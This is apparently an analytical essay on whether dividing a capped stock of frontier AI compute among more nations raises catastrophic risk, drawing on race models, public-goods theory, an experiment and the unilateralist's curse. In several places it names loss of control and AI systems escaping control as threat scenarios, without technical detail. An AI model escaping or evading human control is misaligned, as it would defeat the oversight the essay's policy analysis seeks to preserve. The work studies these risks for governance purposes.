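# Equitable Distribution of Frontier Compute and Catastrophic Risk

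## Why sharing compute differs from sharing carbon

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The largest stocks are in a few rich countries, which *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, calls the "Compute North". Proposals to cap the most powerful compute by international agreement and share it fairly among nations borrow from climate policy, where governments have argued for decades over how to divide the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit. Both problems involve a dangerous activity, a global limit and rich countries that started early, but the harm from carbon depends only on the total emitted. Catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the probability of very large, widely shared harm through loss of control, misuse, war or a seizure of power, may also depend on how many developers there are, how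 closely they compete and how careful each one is.

### Compute and a cap on it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. During training, a neural network (in effect a large set of adjustable numbers) processes the data, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the network's outputs. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, so engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. A frontier training run is large enough to produce one of the most capable models of its day, and can use thousands of specialised chips working together. Frontier compute is compute on that scale, and a frontier developer is a company, state or joint project that decides for itself how to build and release such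 models.

A developer can use the same chips to serve paying customers, to do research that makes models stronger, or to do research that makes them safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sorts a developer's compute into these three uses and reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

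Chips attract regulators because they are physical objects. Officials can count them, sellers can refuse to supply them, large data centres are hard to hide, and a few firms dominate several steps of production. Anyone who obtains a data set, an algorithm or a finished model, by contrast, can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues list ways governments might use this leverage, including spreading AI development across more countries, changing the overall pace of progress and pooling compute in a joint project.

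Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, sketches how a cap would work. A regulator identifies high-stakes training runs by the compute they use and by related signs of capability, sets a ceiling on the compute available for such runs in a given period, and requires developers to hold tradable permits. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak safeguards needs more permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties keep evasion more expensive than compliance. Under a treaty with national shares, each government would first receive a portion of the permits, which it could use itself, pass to a domestic company or, if the rules allowed, sell abroad.

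Climate policy offers three main rules for the size of each portion:

- Equal shares per person: a country's portion follows its population.
- Past use: a country that has already used a great deal receives less of what remains.
- Need: more goes to countries whose people still lack what others have.

Some schemes for sharing carbon account for both population and past use. For example, Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Fairness and Growth*, calculate national shares of the remaining carbon budget under equal cumulative emissions per person.

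### Why a tonne is a tonne

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries, so where it is emitted does not affect how much warming it causes. Warming also rises almost linearly with total emissions, by roughly 0.45°C for each 1,000 billion tonnes, whether one country emits them or two hundred do. At the start of 2026, the world could emit about 130 billion more tonnes, a little over three years of emissions at the present rate, and still have an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C.

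Carbon is therefore fungible: any unit can stand in for any other. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) describes emissions as globally zero-sum, since a unit that one person emits is no longer available to anybody else. If ten million tonnes of allowance move from Germany to Kenya and both countries keep to their limits, the temperature in 2100 is the same. A bad allocation can still do damage indirectly, for instance if a country cannot police its own emitters, but in that case total emissions have changed. With the total fixed, negotiators can settle how much warming to accept and then argue about justice separately.

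The two questions are much harder to separate for compute. Christoph, who favours the borrowing, concedes that "Compute is not harm", and the proposed risk multiplier reflects this, since a carbon market has no need to charge a careless emitter extra for the same tonne. Better algorithms also extract more capability from the same number of operations, so a cap that was strict in one year may be loose three years later, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does not become more potent over time. A regulator could in principle correct for both problems by adjusting the number of permits. A harder problem is that dividing a fixed amount of compute among more holders may itself change the danger.

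### When the number of developers matters

Suppose that n developers each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these probabilities are independent. One developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. Aggregate risk, the probability of catastrophe from all of them together, is then

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 2 percent, the aggregate risk is about 6 percent with three developers, 18 percent with ten and 45 percent with thirty, even though all the developers are equally careful.

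The 2 percent is a round number chosen for the arithmetic. Published figures are personal judgements about AI as a whole. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A 20 percent total risk split evenly among three independent developers would mean about 7 percent each, but these estimates don't divide the risk by developer.

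The formula rests on four assumptions, and each can fail.

Developers may differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Aggregate risk is then one minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one, and a single reckless developer can add more risk than many careful ones. For example, one developer with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe is more dangerous than ten developers at half a percent each, whose combined risk is about 5 percent. The effect of a new share of compute on total risk therefore depends heavily on who receives it.

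Failures may be correlated. If every developer uses the same training method and the method has one fatal flaw, they all fail or none does, and thirty developers are no more dangerous than one. Partial correlation is probably more realistic, because nobody knows how hard it is to control a very capable system, and the difficulty is partly the same for every developer. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, so that no developer carries any risk, or hard, so that each carries a 4 percent risk. The average risk per developer is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of thirty developers fails drops to 35 percent, from 45 percent if failures were independent. For three developers, the chance barely changes.

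The probability p may also shrink as each developer's share shrinks. Under a fixed cap, thirty developers would each hold a tenth of what three would hold, and smaller training runs may produce less dangerous models. To combine the risks of independent developers, we can convert each probability into a hazard, h = −ln(1 − p), and add the hazards. Suppose a developer's hazard is proportional to its compute raised to some power a. When n developers split the cap evenly, total hazard is proportional to n × (1/n)^a, or n^(1−a). If a is 1, total hazard doesn't depend on the number of developers, and compute behaves like carbon. Splitting the cap among more developers raises aggregate risk if a is below 1, meaning a developer's first units of compute add more hazard than later ones, and lowers it if a is above 1, for example because only the largest runs can produce a system that escapes control.

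The table takes three developers at an average of 2 percent each as its starting point and varies the assumption.

| Assumption | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| All fail together or none does | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Even odds that each carries 4% or none carries any | 6% | 17% | 35% |
| Fixed cap, hazard in proportion to compute (a = 1) | 6% | 6% | 6% |
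| Fixed cap, hazard with the square root of compute (a = ½) | 6% | 10% | 17% |
| Fixed cap, hazard with the square of compute (a = 2) | 6% | 2% | under 1% |

No one has measured a, so modellers have to choose how hazard varies with the number of developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, holds the industry's total hazard constant as laboratories join, so each of N laboratories carries one Nth of it. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition and says it is not an estimate of what a real additional developer would do. If the hazard per laboratory is fixed instead, aggregate risk rises with the number of laboratories throughout the calibrated cases, which run from one to five. In both versions every laboratory brings its own compute, so neither tests what happens when a treaty divides a fixed stock.

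Finally, p may depend on n. Adding developers may start a race, in which each gains by arriving first and so has reason to spend less on safety. If p rose from 2 to 4 percent as the field grew from three developers to ten, aggregate risk would be 34 percent rather than 18. But rivals may also catch one another's mistakes. If their scrutiny instead cut p from 2 to 0.5 percent, ten developers would pose slightly less aggregate risk than three.

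### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have a more general way to describe how separate efforts combine. Safety from catastrophe is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that people can use without reducing its availability to others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good equals the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applied these rules to relations between states and treated mutual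 restraint, where states agree on what not to do, as a separate problem. A cap on compute is a case of mutual restraint, whichever rule applies to the danger it is meant to reduce.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines how reliability changes as the number of contributors grows, when some find effort more burdensome than others. If reliability depends on total effort, the contributor who finds effort least burdensome does the work. If it depends on the weakest link, the one who finds effort most burdensome sets the standard for everyone. A larger group is likely to include more extreme contributors of both kinds, so reliability rises with numbers in the first case and falls in the second. If all contributors are identical, however, weakest-link reliability does not change with their number. Under the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, by contrast, each extra developer adds risk even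 when all are equally careful. A growing field may therefore be dangerous because it is more likely to include somebody careless, or because every participant adds another chance of an accident. Safety standards that bind everyone would deal with the careless developer but leave some of the accident risk in place.

Loss of control and deliberate misuse look most like weakest-link problems. Blomquist and colleagues compare them to disease, where an outbreak in one badly monitored place can reach everyone, and conclude that basic safety capabilities have to exist wherever people develop or deploy AI. Finding technical ways to keep AI under control is closer to a best-shot problem. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a system meets its specification, would help every developer once one group had made it. This is an argument for concentrating resources.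 Hirshleifer also found that voluntary effort falls especially short under the best-shot rule.

Carbon is a sum-of-efforts problem, as are other harms that build up with total use, such as the strain data centres put on electricity supplies. Blomquist and colleagues also place the joint development of safety standards in this group, because developers could move to any country that stayed out. The risk of a seizure of power fits none of the three rules well, because it seems to depend on the gap between the strongest developer and the rest. A second strong developer might reduce that risk but increase the risk of an accident.

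### What "equitable distribution" can mean

A demand for a fair share of AI may be a demand for compute, for access or for money. If a latecomer nation, a country with no frontier developer of its own when the limits take effect, receives enough compute to train leading models itself, the number of frontier developers, n, rises. If it receives access to finished systems instead, its hospitals, firms and officials can use models that others have trained. This leaves n unchanged but increases the number of users, some of whom may mean harm. A share of the proceeds need not change either number. Christoph's plan to spend permit revenue on audit capacity and infrastructure in emerging economies is mostly of this last kind. Arrangements that give other countries access, resources or proceeds are commonly called benefit sharing.

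National permits do not determine whether a country gains AI capability or money. Under equal shares per person, a country of 80 million people would receive about one percent of the global compute cap. It might use that share to train a model, pool it with its neighbours' shares, or sell it to an existing developer, in which case the permits would have redistributed money rather than capability.

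There are four competing positions on what to do. Some people argue that the number of frontier developers should stay small, because more developers would increase the danger from racing and from the spread of dangerous capabilities. Others think concentration is the greater danger, because a company or state with sole control of the most capable systems could impose its will, or its mistakes, on everyone else. Advocates for latecomer nations argue that these countries have a just claim to their own capability, which access on terms set by others does not satisfy. Supporters of centralisation would confine frontier development to one project or very few, and give every country a share of what it produces.

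## The case that more developers make a more dangerous race

Supporters of a small field argue that a new developer adds another possible source of accidents and, by increasing competition, makes the existing developers more reckless. Economists and political scientists have modeled this second effect. In all of their models a first rival adds danger, but a third or a tenth rival does so in some models and not others.

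### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that most later ones build on or respond to. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

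The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety, but skimping can decide the race when µ is small. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

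Only the winner can cause a disaster here, so extra teams do not add chances of an accident the way they do in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. The number of teams can affect the risk only by changing the safety level that teams choose.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε changes two things:

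- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). At e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

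More rivals lead to less safety because each team has less to lose by skimping on it. The gain from skimping is the same however many teams there are, but a team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it puts less success of its own at risk. Enmity (e) and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so four teams with e = ½ run the same risk as two teams with e = 1.

### What rivals know about one another

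Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. More capable teams get higher scores in equilibrium, so a team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals fall below it, which happens with probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Balancing gain against cost as before gives s·e·(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which the chosen safety level rises with capability. The solution is s = x/A, with A = e(n − 1) + 1, and any team with capability above A takes full precautions. Averaging 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities gives a risk of

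1 − nµ / ((n + 1)A) if µ is below A, and (A/µ)^n / (n + 1) if µ is above A.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team knows its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to set its safety at s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With n teams the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) as long as µ does not exceed e. When e and µ are both 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. The private-information formula gives the same figures for these values.

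The table applies these formulas to a hostile race, in which skimping on safety helps a team win, and to a milder one, in which capability matters more. When µ is greater than e, the public-information figures come from the same averaging, with the leader's safety capped at 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile race (e = 1, µ = 1)** | | | |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 90% |
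| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| **Milder race (e = ½, µ = 5)** | | | |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 3% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% | 38% |

In the milder race with private information, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Teams skimp on safety only if their capability is below a cutoff, A, so the race is dangerous only when even the best team is below A. Going from two teams to five raises A from 1.5 to 3, because each team has more rivals, but it lowers the chance that every team falls below A from 9 percent to 8 percent. A winner below the cutoff also tends to be closer to it, and so more careful, in a field of five than in a field of two.

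This benefit is narrow. Risk in that row is lowest with four teams, but it is higher with eight teams than with two and reaches 17 percent with ten, because A keeps rising until no team is capable enough to feel safe. The benefit also disappears if teams can see one another's capability.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information tends to make a race more dangerous. That would be a problem for a compute treaty, because inspectors who verify national shares would also reveal who is ahead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to two states whose research also depends on luck. It adds a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. As luck disappears, the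 safety level without information becomes µ/(2e), the earlier result for two teams.

In this model, publishing capabilities lowers risk when states discover they are far apart, because they compete less, and raises it when they discover they are close, because they cut safety drastically to win. The reduction outweighs the increase unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. Verification is therefore less likely to backfire if a modest lead in AI does not settle which state dominates.

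### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A treaty would divide a limited stock of compute, whereas Armstrong's teams do not have to share anything. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the treaty's situation. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

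They also identify a critical market size above which safety is so poor that the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm. Firms still race because, as Dziuda told her university's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. *The Suicide Region* (2025), a model of AGI investment, similarly concludes that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin.

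Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When the number of firms is below the critical size, it can also reduce catastrophic risk, because a firm can spend more on safety without falling behind. Above that size, it increases the risk, probably because a firm that expects to end up worse off even if it succeeds has little reason to spend on safety.

This counts against a tight cap on compute shared among many developers. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they can invest in both safety and capability. A treaty that cut total compute and divided the rest widely would do the opposite, adding competitors and leaving them with less compute. However, the harm comes from developers that respond to the race as firms do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project that puts safety first can lower the overall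 risk despite adding a competitor, because it encourages private firms to be more cautious.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a race in which each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but a catastrophe occurs if the loosest player crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. In this model, a single developer would be fairly careful and two competitors can be extremely reckless, but adding competitors beyond two makes the race safer.

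A player who slightly loosens safety precautions is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. The effect on that player's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that players are most reckless when there are two of them, provided they would gain less from winning than they would lose in a catastrophe. If they would gain more, three players can be more reckless than two.

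Polborn and Armstrong disagree largely because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong's race only the winner can, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's, the least cautious player can destroy everyone whether or not it wins, so adding players does not weaken the reason to be careful. Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for loss of control, because a developer in third place could lose control of a dangerous system during testing. But all of Polborn's players face the same threshold, so an extra player never adds an independent chance of failure. If failures are even partly independent, the added accidents could outweigh the added caution.

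Polborn also finds that in equilibrium all players are equally lax, and that the player who values victory most determines how lax they can be. A cautious newcomer would leave that limit unchanged or tighten it slightly by increasing the number of players. A newcomer willing to take more risk than any existing player could loosen the limit for everyone.

### From two laboratories to four

In Gan's November 2026 model of racing labs, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. If a rule set the same pace for every lab, the chance would be 6 percent.

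The race covers a takeoff period that begins when an AI model automates machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A lab that moves more slowly reaches each new level with more safety knowledge, so in the calibrated model delay reduces danger. Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the amount of hazard one more month of delay must remove before the lab will accept it, so higher hurdles make the race faster.

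Under a common rule the hurdle is r, the monthly discount rate, because waiting costs the industry only the delay in its profits. For a lab racing against N − 1 others it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value at the end of the race. The formula combines two forces. Each lab counts only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds, which turns r into Nr; Gan calls this the hazard externality. Each lab can also take the prize from its rivals by arriving early, which adds κ(N − 1)π. With three labs, discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points a month, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest for the prize 7.5.

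| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule, 3 labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The contest and the hazard externality together produce a faster race than either does alone. With three labs, removing the contest lowers the risk to 12 percent, and removing the hazard externality lowers it to 33 percent. The two reinforce each other because a lab that ignores most of the damage from its speed needs only a small advantage to justify going faster.

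The inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 75 percent risk for three labs comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into capability research. The model shows how the risk would change with the number of labs or the strength of the contest, but because it assumes the 75 percent figure, it provides no evidence for it.

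Gan also tries a starting figure of 25 percent, still well above the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. A common rule then cuts the risk to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. The contest also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule. Its share depends on which of the two forces one removes first, but the average over both orders falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the starting figure is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three labs choose the assumed pace.

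The 6 percent risk also depends on an extreme remedy. With 0.06 percent of compute, capability research nearly stops, and labs take almost six years to finish. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the risk would be 47 percent, not much lower than the 53 percent for two labs racing without any rule, or the 49 percent for three labs if a head start counted for half as much.

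In all these figures, an extra lab affects risk only by changing how fast all the labs go. In Gan's variant with a fixed hazard for each lab, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and falls slightly with four or five. Labs may then be somewhat more cautious in the larger field, so most of the danger that a fourth or fifth lab adds comes from its own accidents.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

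In Gan's model such an accord does not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from speeding up. If auditors induced all three labs to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, the labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same share of compute for safety and a common rule on pace, it would be about 4 percent. Gan does not model the audits themselves, so auditors who caught dangerous systems before release might reduce risk more than these figures imply.

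A voluntary promise to slow down would be fragile too. If one of the three labs cut its research to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's commitment, because in their model competitors slow down in response if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, the race slows properly only under a binding rule on pace or if every lab immediately publishes what it learns about making models more capable.

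### How people behave in a race

Theorists assume that competitors calculate their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually play such a game. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant acted as a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved the company forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more in that round whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The participant in the lead at the end won 100 units.

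A participant who made unsafe choices and then won or tied could lose all their earnings from the game. The probability of this rose with the proportion of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60 and 90 percent groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, while the 10 percent group played less safely than either, by about a third of a standard deviation.

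The opponent's previous choice mattered more. A participant's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This comes from an exploratory analysis, and some of the association may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In another model with a separate baseline for each pair, the estimate was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

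The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each extra step ahead cut a participant's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but that estimate was barely significant and lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round behaviour from the analysis. Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, each extra step ahead instead raised the estimated odds. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another. It cannot show whether more competitors make things worse, because participants always competed in pairs and a participant's mistake harmed nobody else.

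### A laggard that catches up

A country that received a share of frontier compute would probably start behind, and the danger might depend on how far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows through three levels. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build. Once it reaches the second level, it can also choose to deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. At the third level, the technology is safe.

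A state at the first level has no safety margin, because even the weakest system it can deploy is at the limit of what it understands. In one worked example, deploying at that limit causes a disaster 11 percent of the time. Once the state reaches the second level, it can deploy an equally powerful system with a 1 percent risk. Helping it catch up can therefore make the world safer, provided that it would otherwise have deployed at the first level.

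Whether it gambles depends on enmity and on how likely its inferior technology is to succeed. Under conditions that Stafford and colleagues specify, risk follows the product of the two:

- If the product is high, the laggard cuts corners, and shared risk falls once it draws level.
- If the product is in a middle range, the laggard waits, and shared risk rises once it draws level, because both states then deploy a somewhat risky version.
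- If the product is very low, neither state deploys anything until the technology is safe.

A capable and hostile laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may want to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In a version with three states, a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and inferior technology works well, while one leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or inferior technology works poorly. Stafford and colleagues suspect that adding more states to a close race would increase the danger, particularly if states could easily steal one another's secrets, but they do not derive this.

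Their result undermines the claim that a large lead is always safer, but it also complicates the case for helping laggards. A state too far behind to gamble would become more dangerous as it approached the leader and less dangerous only when it had nearly caught up. A treaty that gave it just enough compute to become a plausible contender could therefore leave it at its most dangerous. One possible remedy is a pact like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, where the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

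### What carries over from firms to states

Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write about firms, which differ from states. A government can impose a common rule on the firms in its territory and punish those that break it, but no authority can do the same to governments. A firm that loses the race loses money and market position, while a state may fear for its security. Enmity could therefore be higher between great powers than between companies. It could also be much lower between allies. Stafford and colleagues, for example, think it unlikely that the United Kingdom would trade safety for speed to catch up with the United States. The models mostly assign one level of enmity to every pair of competitors, so they are hard to apply to a treaty among many countries with different alliances.

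The newcomers in these models are also stronger than most latecomer nations would be. Each new lab in Gan's model arrives with as much compute as the others, and each new team in Armstrong's draws its capability from the same range as its rivals. A newcomer that was far behind would put less pressure on the leaders. In the public-information version of Armstrong's race, the winner's safety depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so a team that enters in third place or lower has no effect on risk. Risk rises with the number of teams in that version because a larger field is more likely to have two teams close together at the top. Similarly, under Gan's fitted value of κ, a fourth lab that arrived five years after three evenly matched rivals would have less than a half-percent chance of winning the prize. Such a lab could still have an accident of its own, but it would hardly alter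 the race.

Even among equals, the first rival adds most of the risk. In Armstrong's model without information, at e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is zero for one team, 50 percent for two, and 67, 75 and 80 percent for three, four and five. In Gan's model, a single lab has the same hurdle as an industry under a common rule, so the risk is about 6 percent. A second lab adds 47 percentage points, a third 22 and a fourth 6. The racing argument is thus much stronger against creating a rival to a monopoly than against adding a country to a field where several developers already compete. There, the additional developer's own accidents may be a better reason for concern.

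How close rivals are to each other has no consistent effect on how dangerous the race is. Two evenly matched rivals race hardest in the public-information version of Armstrong's model, while in Stafford's model a tie can be safer than a gap. Which result applies to AI depends on whether a state one step behind could win with inferior technology, which nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

Hostility between developers affects risk more consistently than their number does. Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces risk, and Stafford and colleagues find that it never increases risk. Weakening the rewards for arriving first has a similar effect in several models, including Gan's. The design of a compute treaty could affect hostility as well as the number of developers. In Armstrong's race without information, doubling the enmity between two teams raises risk as much as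 adding two more teams. A treaty that kept the field small by excluding a capable state could lose much of the benefit if that state came to see the leaders' success as a threat. Giving a share of compute to a friendly country far from the frontier would do little to intensify the race.

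## The case that more holders mean more misuse, theft and unilateral action

Even a country that hardly affects the race could publish a dangerous model, lose one to thieves or fail to prevent its misuse. These dangers grow with the number of parties that hold a capability, even if none of them is racing the others.

### The most optimistic judge decides

Suppose several developers have each trained a model that could help researchers cure diseases but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Each must decide whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which would let anyone with enough computing power run and alter the model. All the developers want what is best for the world, and most conclude that publishing would do more harm than good. But if a single developer disagrees, it will publish, and such a model becomes public even though the others held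 back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Several agents each estimate V with an independent random error, and each acts if its estimate is above zero. The earlier formula for aggregate risk, with misjudgements in place of accidents, gives the chance that at least one agent mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one.

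Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and publishing the weights has a true value of −1. A developer publishes only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation too high, which happens about 16 percent of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent.

| True value of publishing | 1 developer | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
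|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 40% | 82% | 99% |
| −2 | 2% | 7% | 21% | 50% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |

The unilateralist's curse is worst when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. If thirty developers could each publish something, rarely would any of them publish it if it were obviously disastrous, but at least one almost certainly would if it were moderately harmful and hard to judge. Frontier models are probably hard to judge, since well-informed people disagree about whether publishing them does more good than harm.

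Developers' misjudgements, like accidents, are probably correlated, so an extra developer adds less risk than the table implies. On the other hand, the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A developer that expected to profit from publishing would do so on weaker evidence that it was beneficial.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence and reasoning before acting. With five developers and a true value of −1, publication occurs 58 percent of the time if each developer decides separately, but only about 1 percent of the time if they act on the average of their estimates. But sharing evidence can be dangerous if it describes how to cause harm, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

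An agent can also correct for the curse on its own. If it is about to do something that nobody else has chosen to do, it is probably the most optimistic of the group, so it should require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four agents do best if each publishes only when its estimate is above 1. This would cut the chance that somebody publishes from 50 to 9 percent when the true value is −1. If the true value were +1, somebody would still publish 94 percent of the time.

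The remaining option is to defer to a law or a vote. A majority vote among the five developers would approve the harmful release only 3 percent of the time. National law is less useful, because the country with the most favourable view of the release will allow it, which recreates the unilateralist's curse among governments. A compute treaty would therefore need a joint procedure for deciding which models its members may publish. If that procedure required unanimity, the most pessimistic member could block releases worth making.

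*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree, noting that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among colleagues with the same access. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from the curse. The objection is weakest for irreversible actions that could cause a catastrophe, because later successes can't make up for it.

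### The least protected copy

A developer that doesn't publish its model still has to protect it from theft. Weights can fill terabytes but are easy to copy, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out, and a thief needs only one copy. If a determined thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing a model from each of three developers and a 30 percent chance of stealing an equally capable one from a fourth, the thief will target the fourth.

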